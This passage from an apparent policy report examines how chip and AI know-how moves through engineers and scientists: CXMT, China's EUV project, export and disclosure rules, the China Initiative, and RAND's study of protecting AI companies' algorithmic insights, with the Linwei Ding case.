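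Analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026) put CXMT three to four years behind the Korean companies. Samsung began making 18-nanometre DRAM in early 2016 and CXMT began making a similar generation in 2019, so the lag has hardly changed. A single stolen recipe from 2016 could not have kept the lag constant through several new generations. Either more technology leaked, as prosecutors allege, or CXMT learned to develop its own, and probably both. CXMT spent 11 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026. *CXMT completes engineering sample validation for sixth-generation DRAM technology platform*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, includes the company's claim that it was the first to validate samples of a more compact memory cell that Samsung and SK hynix are also developing.

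### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

CXMT could buy most of the machines it needed, but Chinese engineers had to build an EUV machine themselves. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

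Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who knew the technology but faced fewer professional constraints. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. At work, he met former colleagues who were also using aliases.

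The sources thought the work would have been nearly impossible without these engineers, but they did not describe stolen drawings. Besides the engineers' experience, the project had hardware, including parts salvaged from older ASML machines, second-hand purchases made through intermediaries, and restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera over each desk records them. This looks like an attempt to recover and record some of what ASML's own staff learned by practice.

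Even with these people and parts, the project has not solved the problem of the optics. EUV machines focus light with mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make, and the project has struggled to obtain anything comparable. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from a first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019.

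Claims of progress continued in 2026, when a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said produced more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which summarises an October report in The Korea Herald, says experts doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

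No court has tested the account of the Shenzhen project, and Reuters could not establish whether ASML had sued anyone involved. An earlier case suggests that a lawsuit might achieve little. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

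This is better evidence than the earlier cases that controls on official channels push a buyer towards private ones. The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales in 2018. China launched a drive to recruit chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan, and Huawei recruiters have approached ASML staff since at least 2020. But the drive covered chip experts generally. CXMT was hiring Samsung's engineers in 2016, well before the main American chip controls, and Liang joined Samsung for reasons unrelated to export controls. Blocking EUV sales probably made ASML's engineers more valuable to China, but companies also poach engineers when no sales are blocked.

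### Contracts, trade secrets and core technologies

Employers rely first on contracts. A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a rival for a set period, while a confidentiality clause has no time limit but restricts only what the employee may reveal. Non-competes eventually expire, as Liang's career shows. CXMT allegedly evaded Samsung's by setting up a fake fertiliser company to employ people who were not yet free to join a competitor. ASML told Reuters that it could not control where former employees worked, and European privacy law limits its ability to track them.

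Trade-secret protection lasts longer, but a company has to identify a secret and show that someone took, used or was likely to disclose it. This is fairly easy to prove if someone copied a recipe, but very hard if the knowledge is an engineer's sense of which experiments will fail.

South Korea's government designates national core technologies under its industrial technology protection law, and companies need its approval or must notify it before exporting them. Leaking one abroad is a crime. The maximum sentence for leaks was 15 years at the end of 2025, although courts often gave less than five years or suspended the sentence. Another law, in force since 2022, lets companies in strategic industries sign agreements with designated specialists that restrict their moves to foreign competitors.

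Korean cases involving leaks abroad rose from 12 in 2022 to 27 in 2024, according to Financial News. Investigators may simply have been looking harder. Some of the offences were small. In August 2026 an appeal court upheld an 18-month prison sentence for a former SK hynix employee who had leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a job (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

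Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 so that stealing "national core key technologies" for use abroad carries up to 12 years in prison. These technologies include the know-how for making chips at 14 nanometres and below. People who work on them with government funding also need permission to travel to mainland China. In August 2025 prosecutors used the law in a case involving TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The main defendant had gone to work for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, so the law covers leaks to friendly countries as well as to China.

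### The October 2022 rule on Americans

The United States instead regulated the engineer's work. A Commerce Department rule of October 2022 required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule applied to factories making logic chips with FinFET or similar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

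Unlike the deemed-export rules, this rule could require a licence even if nobody revealed anything, for example when an American serviced an entirely foreign machine in one of these factories. This made it easier to enforce, because a company can check an employee's nationality and workplace more easily than what the employee says.

Within days, the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Commerce Department soon clarified that the rule did not cover clerical work. A year later it exempted people working for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries, which removed much of the disruption for foreign firms.

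The rule's later effects are much harder to determine. The same package blocked equipment exports, and YMTC went on a trade blacklist two months later, so nobody can isolate the effect of losing American staff. Three people told Reuters that export restrictions as a whole had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Yet YMTC ranked third in the world by flash-memory shipments in the second quarter of 2026, and TechInsights measured the finest features in CXMT's fourth-generation DRAM at 14.8 nanometres, well past the rule's original threshold.

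The rule also did not apply to a Korean at CXMT or a former ASML engineer, unless they held an American passport or green card. Some people can change their status. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's 2024 report listed him as Chinese. According to two of Reuters' sources, China gave Chinese passports to some people on the Shenzhen project who were naturalised citizens of other countries, and let them keep both passports, although it officially prohibits dual citizenship.

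### The case for letting engineers move

TSMC itself benefited a good deal from a job move. Its founder, Morris Chang, spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, the company that Bucy later ran, before going to Taiwan. Most engineers who change employers steal nothing, and a rule strict enough to prevent another case like Liang's would also stop many people from using ordinary professional skills.

There is fairly good evidence that non-compete agreements reduce job mobility and patenting. Michigan unintentionally began allowing them in 1985, when it repealed an old law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that the state's inventors then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was largest for specialists, and chip engineers are often highly specialised. *Innovation and the Enforceability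 of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) studied changes in state law and estimated that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16–19% over ten years.

Employers argue that they invest less in people who can leave at any time. Starr (2019), in *Consider This*, did find more training in states that enforced non-competes, but also lower wages.

The national security argument concerns engineers who move to a military rival, which benefits while their old country bears the loss. When an engineer moves between two Californian companies, by contrast, the second may gain what the first loses, and the country can benefit overall. Patent studies within the United States do not count the loss from moves to a rival country, so they cannot show that free movement to China would be a good policy.

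In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes, inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them, especially the more productive inventors. A country that makes its engineers hard to hire may likewise lose some of them abroad or fail to attract foreign ones. Limiting controls to a few technologies and to destinations that pose a military threat would reduce this risk, but it would still allow moves like Liang's to Samsung, which he later left for SMIC.

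## Policing scientists' private ties to China since 2018

University scientists, unlike chip makers, usually intend to publish what they find. Directive 189 and the export rules leave most of this fundamental research unrestricted. American professors can therefore lawfully explain much of their work to colleagues in China, and may even run a second laboratory there. But if a federal agency pays for their research at home, they must tell it about their other posts, grants and financial interests. From 2018 the US government used this disclosure requirement to police scientists' private ties to China.

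In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote to American universities asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that soon extended to professors.

### What NIH looked for

Both agencies wanted to know about Chinese grants, posts at Chinese universities and contracts with talent programmes. These programmes are Chinese state schemes that recruit scientists and engineers from abroad, full-time or part-time. Thousand Talents is the best known. Joining such a programme is not necessarily illegal in the United States, as the biochemists' society ASBMB pointed out in a review of the initiative's first two years.

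A talent contract resembles a formal channel because it has written terms, but when the scientist's American employer and funder have not seen those terms, the arrangement is as hard for them to supervise as a private friendship. A duty to disclose is meant to turn such ties into formal ones.

NIH staff compared grant documents with published papers, which usually list an author's employers and funders. If the two did not match, NIH could raise the matter with the university. NIH's concerns included overlap (two funders paying for the same work), overcommitment (a scientist promising more working time than he had) and hidden financial conflicts, according to testimony published by its parent department, HHS (2024).

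*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives NIH's own count. By June 12, 2026, the agency had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted institutions in 273 cases. About nine in ten of these cases concerned China.

| Finding or outcome | Cases | Share of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
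| Undisclosed talent award | 140 | 51% |
| Undisclosed equity, patent or other significant financial interest | 54 | 20% |
| No violation found | 10 | 4% |
| Scientist resigned or lost the job | 122 | 45% |
| Criminal conviction | 3 | 1% |

One case can appear in several rows. NIH and the universities reached these findings without a trial, and the summary has no category for technology or know-how that reached China.

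The mix of cases also depended on who found them. Of the 53 cases from the FBI, 49 involved an undisclosed talent award, compared with 50 of the 135 found by NIH staff. The FBI was probably searching for talent programmes, so its cases do not show how common such awards were among scientists.

New cases peaked in 2019 and have fallen since. Scientists may have become more careful, or NIH may have worked through the obvious mismatches first.

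### What the prosecutors proved

An MIT Technology Review analysis counted 77 China Initiative cases with at least 150 defendants by December 2021 (cited in The Daily Northwestern, 2025). About 75% had not produced a conviction, though some were still open. By then the Justice Department had shifted its attention from espionage to "research integrity", which mostly meant failures to disclose.

*Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) cites Justice Department figures that list only 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, none with evidence of espionage. The engineering magazine ASEE Prism (2022) found two trade-secret cases among the academics' convictions, but no espionage. By another count, about two dozen academic scientists faced criminal charges. The totals probably differ because they are based on different dates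 and definitions of an academic case.

Most of the convictions of professors were for false statements or tax offenses. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports that a jury found the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber had lied to the FBI about his ties to China and left income from a Chinese university off his tax returns. Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas, pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts against him, for a false statement to the FBI, and the government agreed to drop the rest, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022).

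Texas A&M University dismissed Zhengdong Cheng, a materials scientist with ties to Chinese universities, in 2020. In September 2022 he admitted making false statements to NASA in a grant application, and in exchange prosecutors dropped the fraud and conspiracy charges. Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, reports that Cheng accepted a sentence of 13 months, which he had already served, repaid the $86,876 grant and paid a $20,000 fine. His plea did not establish that any NASA technology had gone to China.

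The prosecution of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, collapsed over several years. It began with an authorship dispute. According to Colorado Lawyer's *United States v. Tao* (2024), a visiting scholar threatened to report Tao to the FBI as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. The FBI arrested him in 2019, and he eventually faced ten federal charges, none for espionage.

In April 2022 a jury convicted Tao on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Tao schemed to deprive the funding agencies or the university of anything of value. The remaining conviction, for the false statement, concerned a form he had given his university. An appeal court reversed it in July 2024 because both agencies had decided to fund his research before he submitted the form, so his answer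 could not have affected their decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-University of Kansas Professor Wins False Statement Appeal*, 2024).

The Tenth Circuit (2024) wrote that Tao had concealed a relationship with a Chinese university, but it found that this concealment was not the federal crime the government had charged. The ruling came 1,786 days after his arrest and ended the initiative's last case against a university academic, according to The Star's *Why the spectre of another Trump term haunts China-born scientists* (2024).

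The case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had failed faster. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy, and a year later they told the court they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney who brought the charges, had by then written that the initiative had "lost its focus", according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*.

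The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, head of its national security division, said grouping the cases together had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China (WorldECR, 2022).

The small number of theft convictions after more than three years of FBI investigations is fairly good evidence that outright theft was uncommon among the academics the FBI examined. Its agents could search laboratories, emails and bank records, which the Corson panel could not. But prosecutors charge what they can prove, so valuable technology may still have left American universities without leading to a theft case. The number of convictions is also much weaker evidence about how much technology was transferred through lawful teaching.

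### Are disclosure rules more than paperwork?

Supporters of scrutiny point first to the Chinese state's role. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, warned of "non-traditional collectors" such as researchers and graduate students. He told Congress in 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government, a rise of 1,300% over a few years. The number of open cases reflects the FBI's effort as well as the threat, and many of the cases had nothing to do with universities.

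In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Tromblay (2025) accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and can even help innovation, but argues that China has exploited it for decades through talent programmes and newer "foreign expert" schemes. Tromblay considers insiders the most damaging route for espionage. The conviction of the Google engineer Linwei Ding shows that insiders do steal technology, though he worked for a company.

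The Bucy report's distinction between active and passive transfer gives supporters of this policing a better argument than the theft cases do. A professor with a part-time post in China can work beside students there for months, correct their mistakes and return the following year. If the state pays for the post, it can also choose the subject.

Supporters also cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. This general duty is not evidence that returning scientists routinely report what they learned, as Soviet visitors had to.

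Critics reply that disclosure rules detect reporting failures, not transfers of know-how. A scientist who reports every post and grant can teach a valuable technique in Shanghai without breaking the rules, while one who hides a small grant breaks them even if he taught nobody anything. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, found very little evidence that the initiative had uncovered trade secrets moving to China early. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, wanted the Justice Department to separate research-integrity cases from espionage cases.

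Allison Lerner, a former inspector general of the National Science Foundation, defended enforcing the disclosure rules. A funding agency has good reason to know whether someone else is already paying for the same experiment, or whether a full-time professor spends part of the year at another laboratory. Undisclosed posts are also more worrying than disclosed ones, because nobody at home can ask what the work involves.

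The rules therefore make sense as protection for public money. They control know-how only indirectly. They can discourage a long undisclosed stay in a Chinese laboratory, but they do not limit what a scientist may teach once he has declared the stay.

### Effects on scientists who were never accused

The best-known survey is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities responded. Xie, Lin and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which was founded in response to Chen's case.

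Among the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Of the 445 who wanted to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which fits the critics' account of the rules. If they stopped applying, they would escape the disclosure duties attached to federal grants, and the government would know less about their foreign ties.

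The survey is good evidence that many scientists were afraid, but not of the exact number. No complete list of such scientists exists, so the researchers could not draw a random sample. Frightened people may also have been more willing to answer or to stress the harm, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both biases would exaggerate the initiative's effect. They asked each person only once, so they had no earlier answers for comparison. Respondents also cited anti-Asian hate and violence almost as often as government investigations when explaining why they felt unsafe.

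Xie and colleagues also used the institutional affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists who returned to China. By 2018, junior scientists were already returning each year at four to five times the 2005–2010 level, and experienced scientists at three to four times. By 2021, both groups were returning at five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, reports that 900 Chinese-born scientists left in 2010 and more than 2,600 in 2021.

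Departures sped up after 2018, but much of the increase came before the initiative began. China offered generous research money and prestigious posts throughout, and the pandemic disrupted careers in 2020 and 2021. Junior life scientists returned at a slower rate after 2018, which counts against the idea that the NIH inquiries drove the whole trend. Very few scientists returned compared with the number who stayed.

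Individual departures could still matter, because a professor who moves for good takes his tacit knowledge with him and no longer has to report to an American funder. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China and now leads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. If scrutiny contributes to a professor's move, it leads to a more complete transfer of knowledge than the part-time post it was meant to prevent would have.

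Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used a stronger design for studying cause and effect, called difference-in-differences. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries, and measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in citations to newer papers, does not affect the estimate.

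Relative to the second group, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1% fewer papers in the medical database PubMed, and citations to their PubMed papers fell by 10.1%. At the start, those with Chinese collaborators received more than three times as many citations, so the researchers reweighted the data to make the groups' earlier records comparable. The two groups followed similar trends before 2018, and the gap began to change in 2019, before the pandemic.

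This makes it likely that something connected with China harmed these scientists' output, but it does not show that the NIH inquiries were the cause. The China Initiative and the trade war began in the same year, and China's pandemic restrictions later made joint work harder. The decline was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on Chinese collaborators, which supports the political explanation. But scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, so any effect came mainly from a general chill. Citations may also have fallen because other researchers avoided citing these scientists, even if their work was as good as before.

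Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the numbers. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them nearly had to close his laboratory. Others had not been investigated but avoided new Chinese projects because a reporting mistake might get them into trouble. Some had depended on laboratories, machines or graduate students in China.

The fields with the largest estimated effects grew more slowly in both countries, and the association was somewhat stronger for China. This is a correlation across fields, based on counts of published papers. A supporter of tighter controls might regard less collaboration as the purpose of the policy, but the correlation does not show that China lost any military capability, or that its losses justified the harm to American medical research.

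### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Congress went beyond requiring disclosure in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which excludes participants in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards even if they declare their contracts. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had links to organisations that support China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would also revoke visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Visa decisions restrict personal contact more than disclosure rules do, but officials have to judge people mostly by their affiliations.

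An attempt to bring back the China Initiative failed. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 to advance a spending package with language directing the Justice Department to restore the initiative's policies. Lawmakers removed the language in January 2026 after 82 groups supported a letter against it.

Scrutiny has increased nonetheless. Seth (2026) reported in June in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* that immigration lawyers and activists saw a renewed campaign against Chinese scientists. According to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher said most investigations had not yet led to charges, and Californian lawyer Clay Zhu said the authorities now preferred less visible civil enforcement.

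The new criminal cases involve younger people on temporary visas. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美重啟中國計畫*, relaying investigations by Science and the Chronicle of Higher Education, reported that the US government had removed four Chinese postdoctoral researchers from the country after convictions. One case concerned a wheat fungus that prosecutors called a potential agroterrorism weapon, though plant scientists said it was already widespread in the United States. Others concerned mislabelled shipments of ordinary laboratory material. Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University spent four months in detention over E. coli samples before pleading guilty in April 2026.

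These researchers had brought material into the United States. Their cases may raise questions about biosafety or honesty at customs, but they are no evidence that American know-how went to China. The same article reports that some leading Chinese scientists now prefer Europe, Britain or Singapore. This evidence is anecdotal but consistent with the earlier survey.

Some analysts want the government to go further. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called for wider screening of academics with clear or suspected ties to Beijing and for blocking joint projects with Chinese institutions that work with the military. Blocking named institutions would at least target likely military users, whereas screening people for suspected ties would affect many scientists who have none.

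The Pentagon has begun to make universities do more of this checking. On August 17, 2026, it ordered 30 of them to audit their relationships with listed foreign institutions, end problematic ones where necessary and report by August 31 to remain eligible for research funding, according to *Harvard Global and the Forty-Year Failure to Follow Foreign Research Money* (Lyons-Weiler, 2026), an article in a personal newsletter. Universities can search records of grants, contracts and joint papers in two weeks, but they can hardly find out what scientists have taught their visitors in that time.

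## Algorithmic know-how in AI companies

Until a few years ago, AI companies published much of what they knew about building models. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. But OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google's laboratory DeepMind had begun delaying strategic papers on generative AI by six months.

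A company that stops publishing its methods still has to keep them from leaving by other routes. In a July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND tried to list those routes and the defences each would need.

### What counts as an insight

The study's definition of an algorithmic insight covers both the idea and the code that implements it. It excludes model weights, raw data, computing power and public general knowledge.

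Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights by the stage at which developers use them:

- **Training insights** improve the model before or during its main training. They include new architectures, better ways to clean data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more data and computing power.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model that has already learned from its main body of data. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. These methods usually cost little compared with the main training.
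- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use, for example by storing its numbers less precisely or prompting it to work through a problem in steps.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the lead time an insight provides. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so an insight that halves it once is worth about eight months of average algorithmic progress. It saves less time for a rival that is also adding chips quickly. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have added a roughly threefold annual gain, for a combined improvement of about fifteenfold a year. At that pace, a doubling takes about three months. These figures are averages over many techniques, including published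 ones, so they do not show the value of any particular secret.

### A sentence and a pipeline

Some training ideas fit in a sentence, such as DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" result that developers could get a better model from the same amount of computation by training a smaller one on more text than they had been using. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on), so a model a quarter of the size can train on four times as much text with the same computation. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, performed better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

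DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find that, as the computing budget grows, model size and the amount of training text should increase in equal proportion. If DeepMind had kept the result secret, a rival who was told this rule and the best ratio of text to parameters could have skipped most of those experiments.

A large training pipeline, by contrast, consists of the code and procedures that prepare the data, divide the work among thousands of chips and restart the job when something breaks. The table compares the two examples on the study's six properties.

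| Property | One-sentence training idea | Large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One person can remember it | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Anyone who plans a training run needs it | Many engineers need parts of it, but few need all of it |
| Medium | Memory, slides, messages | Code, settings, documents and engineers' unwritten experience |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it if the company reveals the model's size and amount of data | Outsiders see little except the finished model |
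| Transferability | Works for most large language models | Needs adapting to another company's chips and software |
| Shelf life | Lasts until a rival runs similar experiments | Parts go out of date as chips and models change |

An insight's size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it gets out, while its transferability and shelf life mostly affect how much a rival gains from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that its most important methods are also its largest.

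The two examples also overlap. A pipeline may depend on a few small tricks, and an engineer can describe one of them without taking any code.

### How the experts ranked the threats

The study's evidence came mainly from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten others contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants answered yes or no to whether attackers of different abilities could use each method of acquiring insights. The weakest attacker was an amateur with up to $1,000, and the strongest was a state prepared to spend up to $1 billion on one operation. The researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale and compared them with ratings of the defences. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and reviewed published cases.

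The final list has 44 methods, 38 of them from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The additions include former employees, conversations that an outsider steers towards a secret, and people reading screens over an employee's shoulder. Such methods would be useless for copying a file of several terabytes but may be enough to obtain a short idea.

Participants were consistently most concerned about human contact, including spies recruiting staff and employees saying too much at a conference or a party. These problems need different controls, because a spy who steers a conversation is engaged in covert acquisition, while a researcher who explains her work to a friend is using an informal channel. The study also describes former employees as a threat, even when they take no files and do not realise that something they remember is a company secret.

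All of this is expert judgement. The participants rated what an attacker could do, but nobody counted how often insights had leaked or measured what rivals gained. The group included eight people from security engineering or security leadership and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one whose listed expertise was AI research. Security specialists know how organisations lose secrets, but they are less well placed to judge whether a rival could use a training method after hearing a short description of it.

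### What protection would cost researchers

The study's main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that people see only what their work requires. A careless or dishonest employee can then reveal only part of the company's methods. The study sets out five cumulative levels of protection, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | What changes for researchers |
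|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Very little beyond ordinary login and device security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it; staff get security training and formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment, no personal devices for research, spot checks and monitoring of unusual behaviour |
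| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Two people must approve access to the most sensitive work; companies restrict travel, review publications and social media, and require staff to report relationships |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No remote work on insights, vetting like that for a security clearance, tighter travel limits and possibly housing on site |

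In one example from the study, a researcher who prepares training data wants to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data mixtures. At level 1 she could probably open the other team's files. At level 3 she would get a summary that left out the recipe's details, and the company would log the transfer. At level 5 she would not know who worked on the other team, and security staff would check the summary before someone handed it over on a physical device.

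This would protect the recipe, but it might stop her from noticing that the other team had misunderstood her data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise this problem, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. If compartments slowed a company's research by 10%, it would lose more than a month of progress every year. That could be worthwhile if it prevented a leak that would have saved a rival six months of work, but not if the rival was about to discover the method anyway.

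The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels, which many companies have probably reached already. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical protections such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth it, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. The study does not recommend a level for any company, but it warns that the top two levels could take years to prepare and might need government help.

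### The OpenAI breach and the Google files

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told senators that the hacker extracted proprietary information about how the company develops its technology (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

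The OpenAI breach was a case of covert acquisition, but it exposed informal conversations in which employees had written the sort of thing they might otherwise have said in person. OpenAI did not announce the breach at the time. According to the Times, OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. There is no public evidence that a rival used what the hacker found.

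The case of Linwei Ding is much better documented. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential material to a personal account in May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 files over almost a year. During that time, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and told its staff that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

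A jury convicted him in January 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists what he stole, including details of Google's custom AI chips, its graphics processor systems, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a network card. The list does not include the weights of Google's models or the methods used to train them. The coordination software comes close to the RAND study's idea of an insight, but much of the rest was hardware design.

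Ding's conduct also suggests that some valuable know-how is too detailed to fit in a sentence. He had worked on the platform for three years before he began copying files, so he already knew a good deal about it, yet he took more than 2,000 pages. The files presumably contained details that he could not remember or had never worked on. Similarly, CXMT allegedly wanted Samsung's written recipe as well as its engineers.

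According to the indictment, Google limited the relevant files to staff who needed them, logged transfers out of its network, and compared employees' login locations with their door-badge scans. But Ding needed access to do his job. Google noticed new uploads only in December 2023, when he was in China. A colleague had been scanning his badge in California to make it look as if he were at work. Google discovered the earlier copying later that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive.

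Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage but upheld seven for trade-secret theft. Espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. The judge found too little evidence of this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023, according to his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023, after the main uploads.

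On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought that the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, put the number of sanctioned entities at five. Sanctions make it harder for these companies to do business, but cannot recover knowledge the companies already have.

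### When researchers change employers

Investigators could trace Ding's files, but Toner told the Senate that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets between companies and countries in their heads. She gave no figures, though as a former board member she had some chance to see how the industry works.

American AI companies have few ways to stop researchers from moving to competitors. Many of the largest are in California, which does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so a company that loses a researcher there usually has to rely on trade-secret law. DeepMind can be stricter in Britain. Business Insider reported in 2025 that it was paying some departing staff there to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

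In the best-known early case, Waymo, which had begun as Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber in 2017 after an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, left the project to start a company that Uber then bought. Waymo alleged that he had downloaded about 14,000 files. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret.

Elon Musk's company xAI brought similar claims about language models. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the second complaint but let xAI amend it. She found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself had encouraged the thefts or used what the employees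 took.

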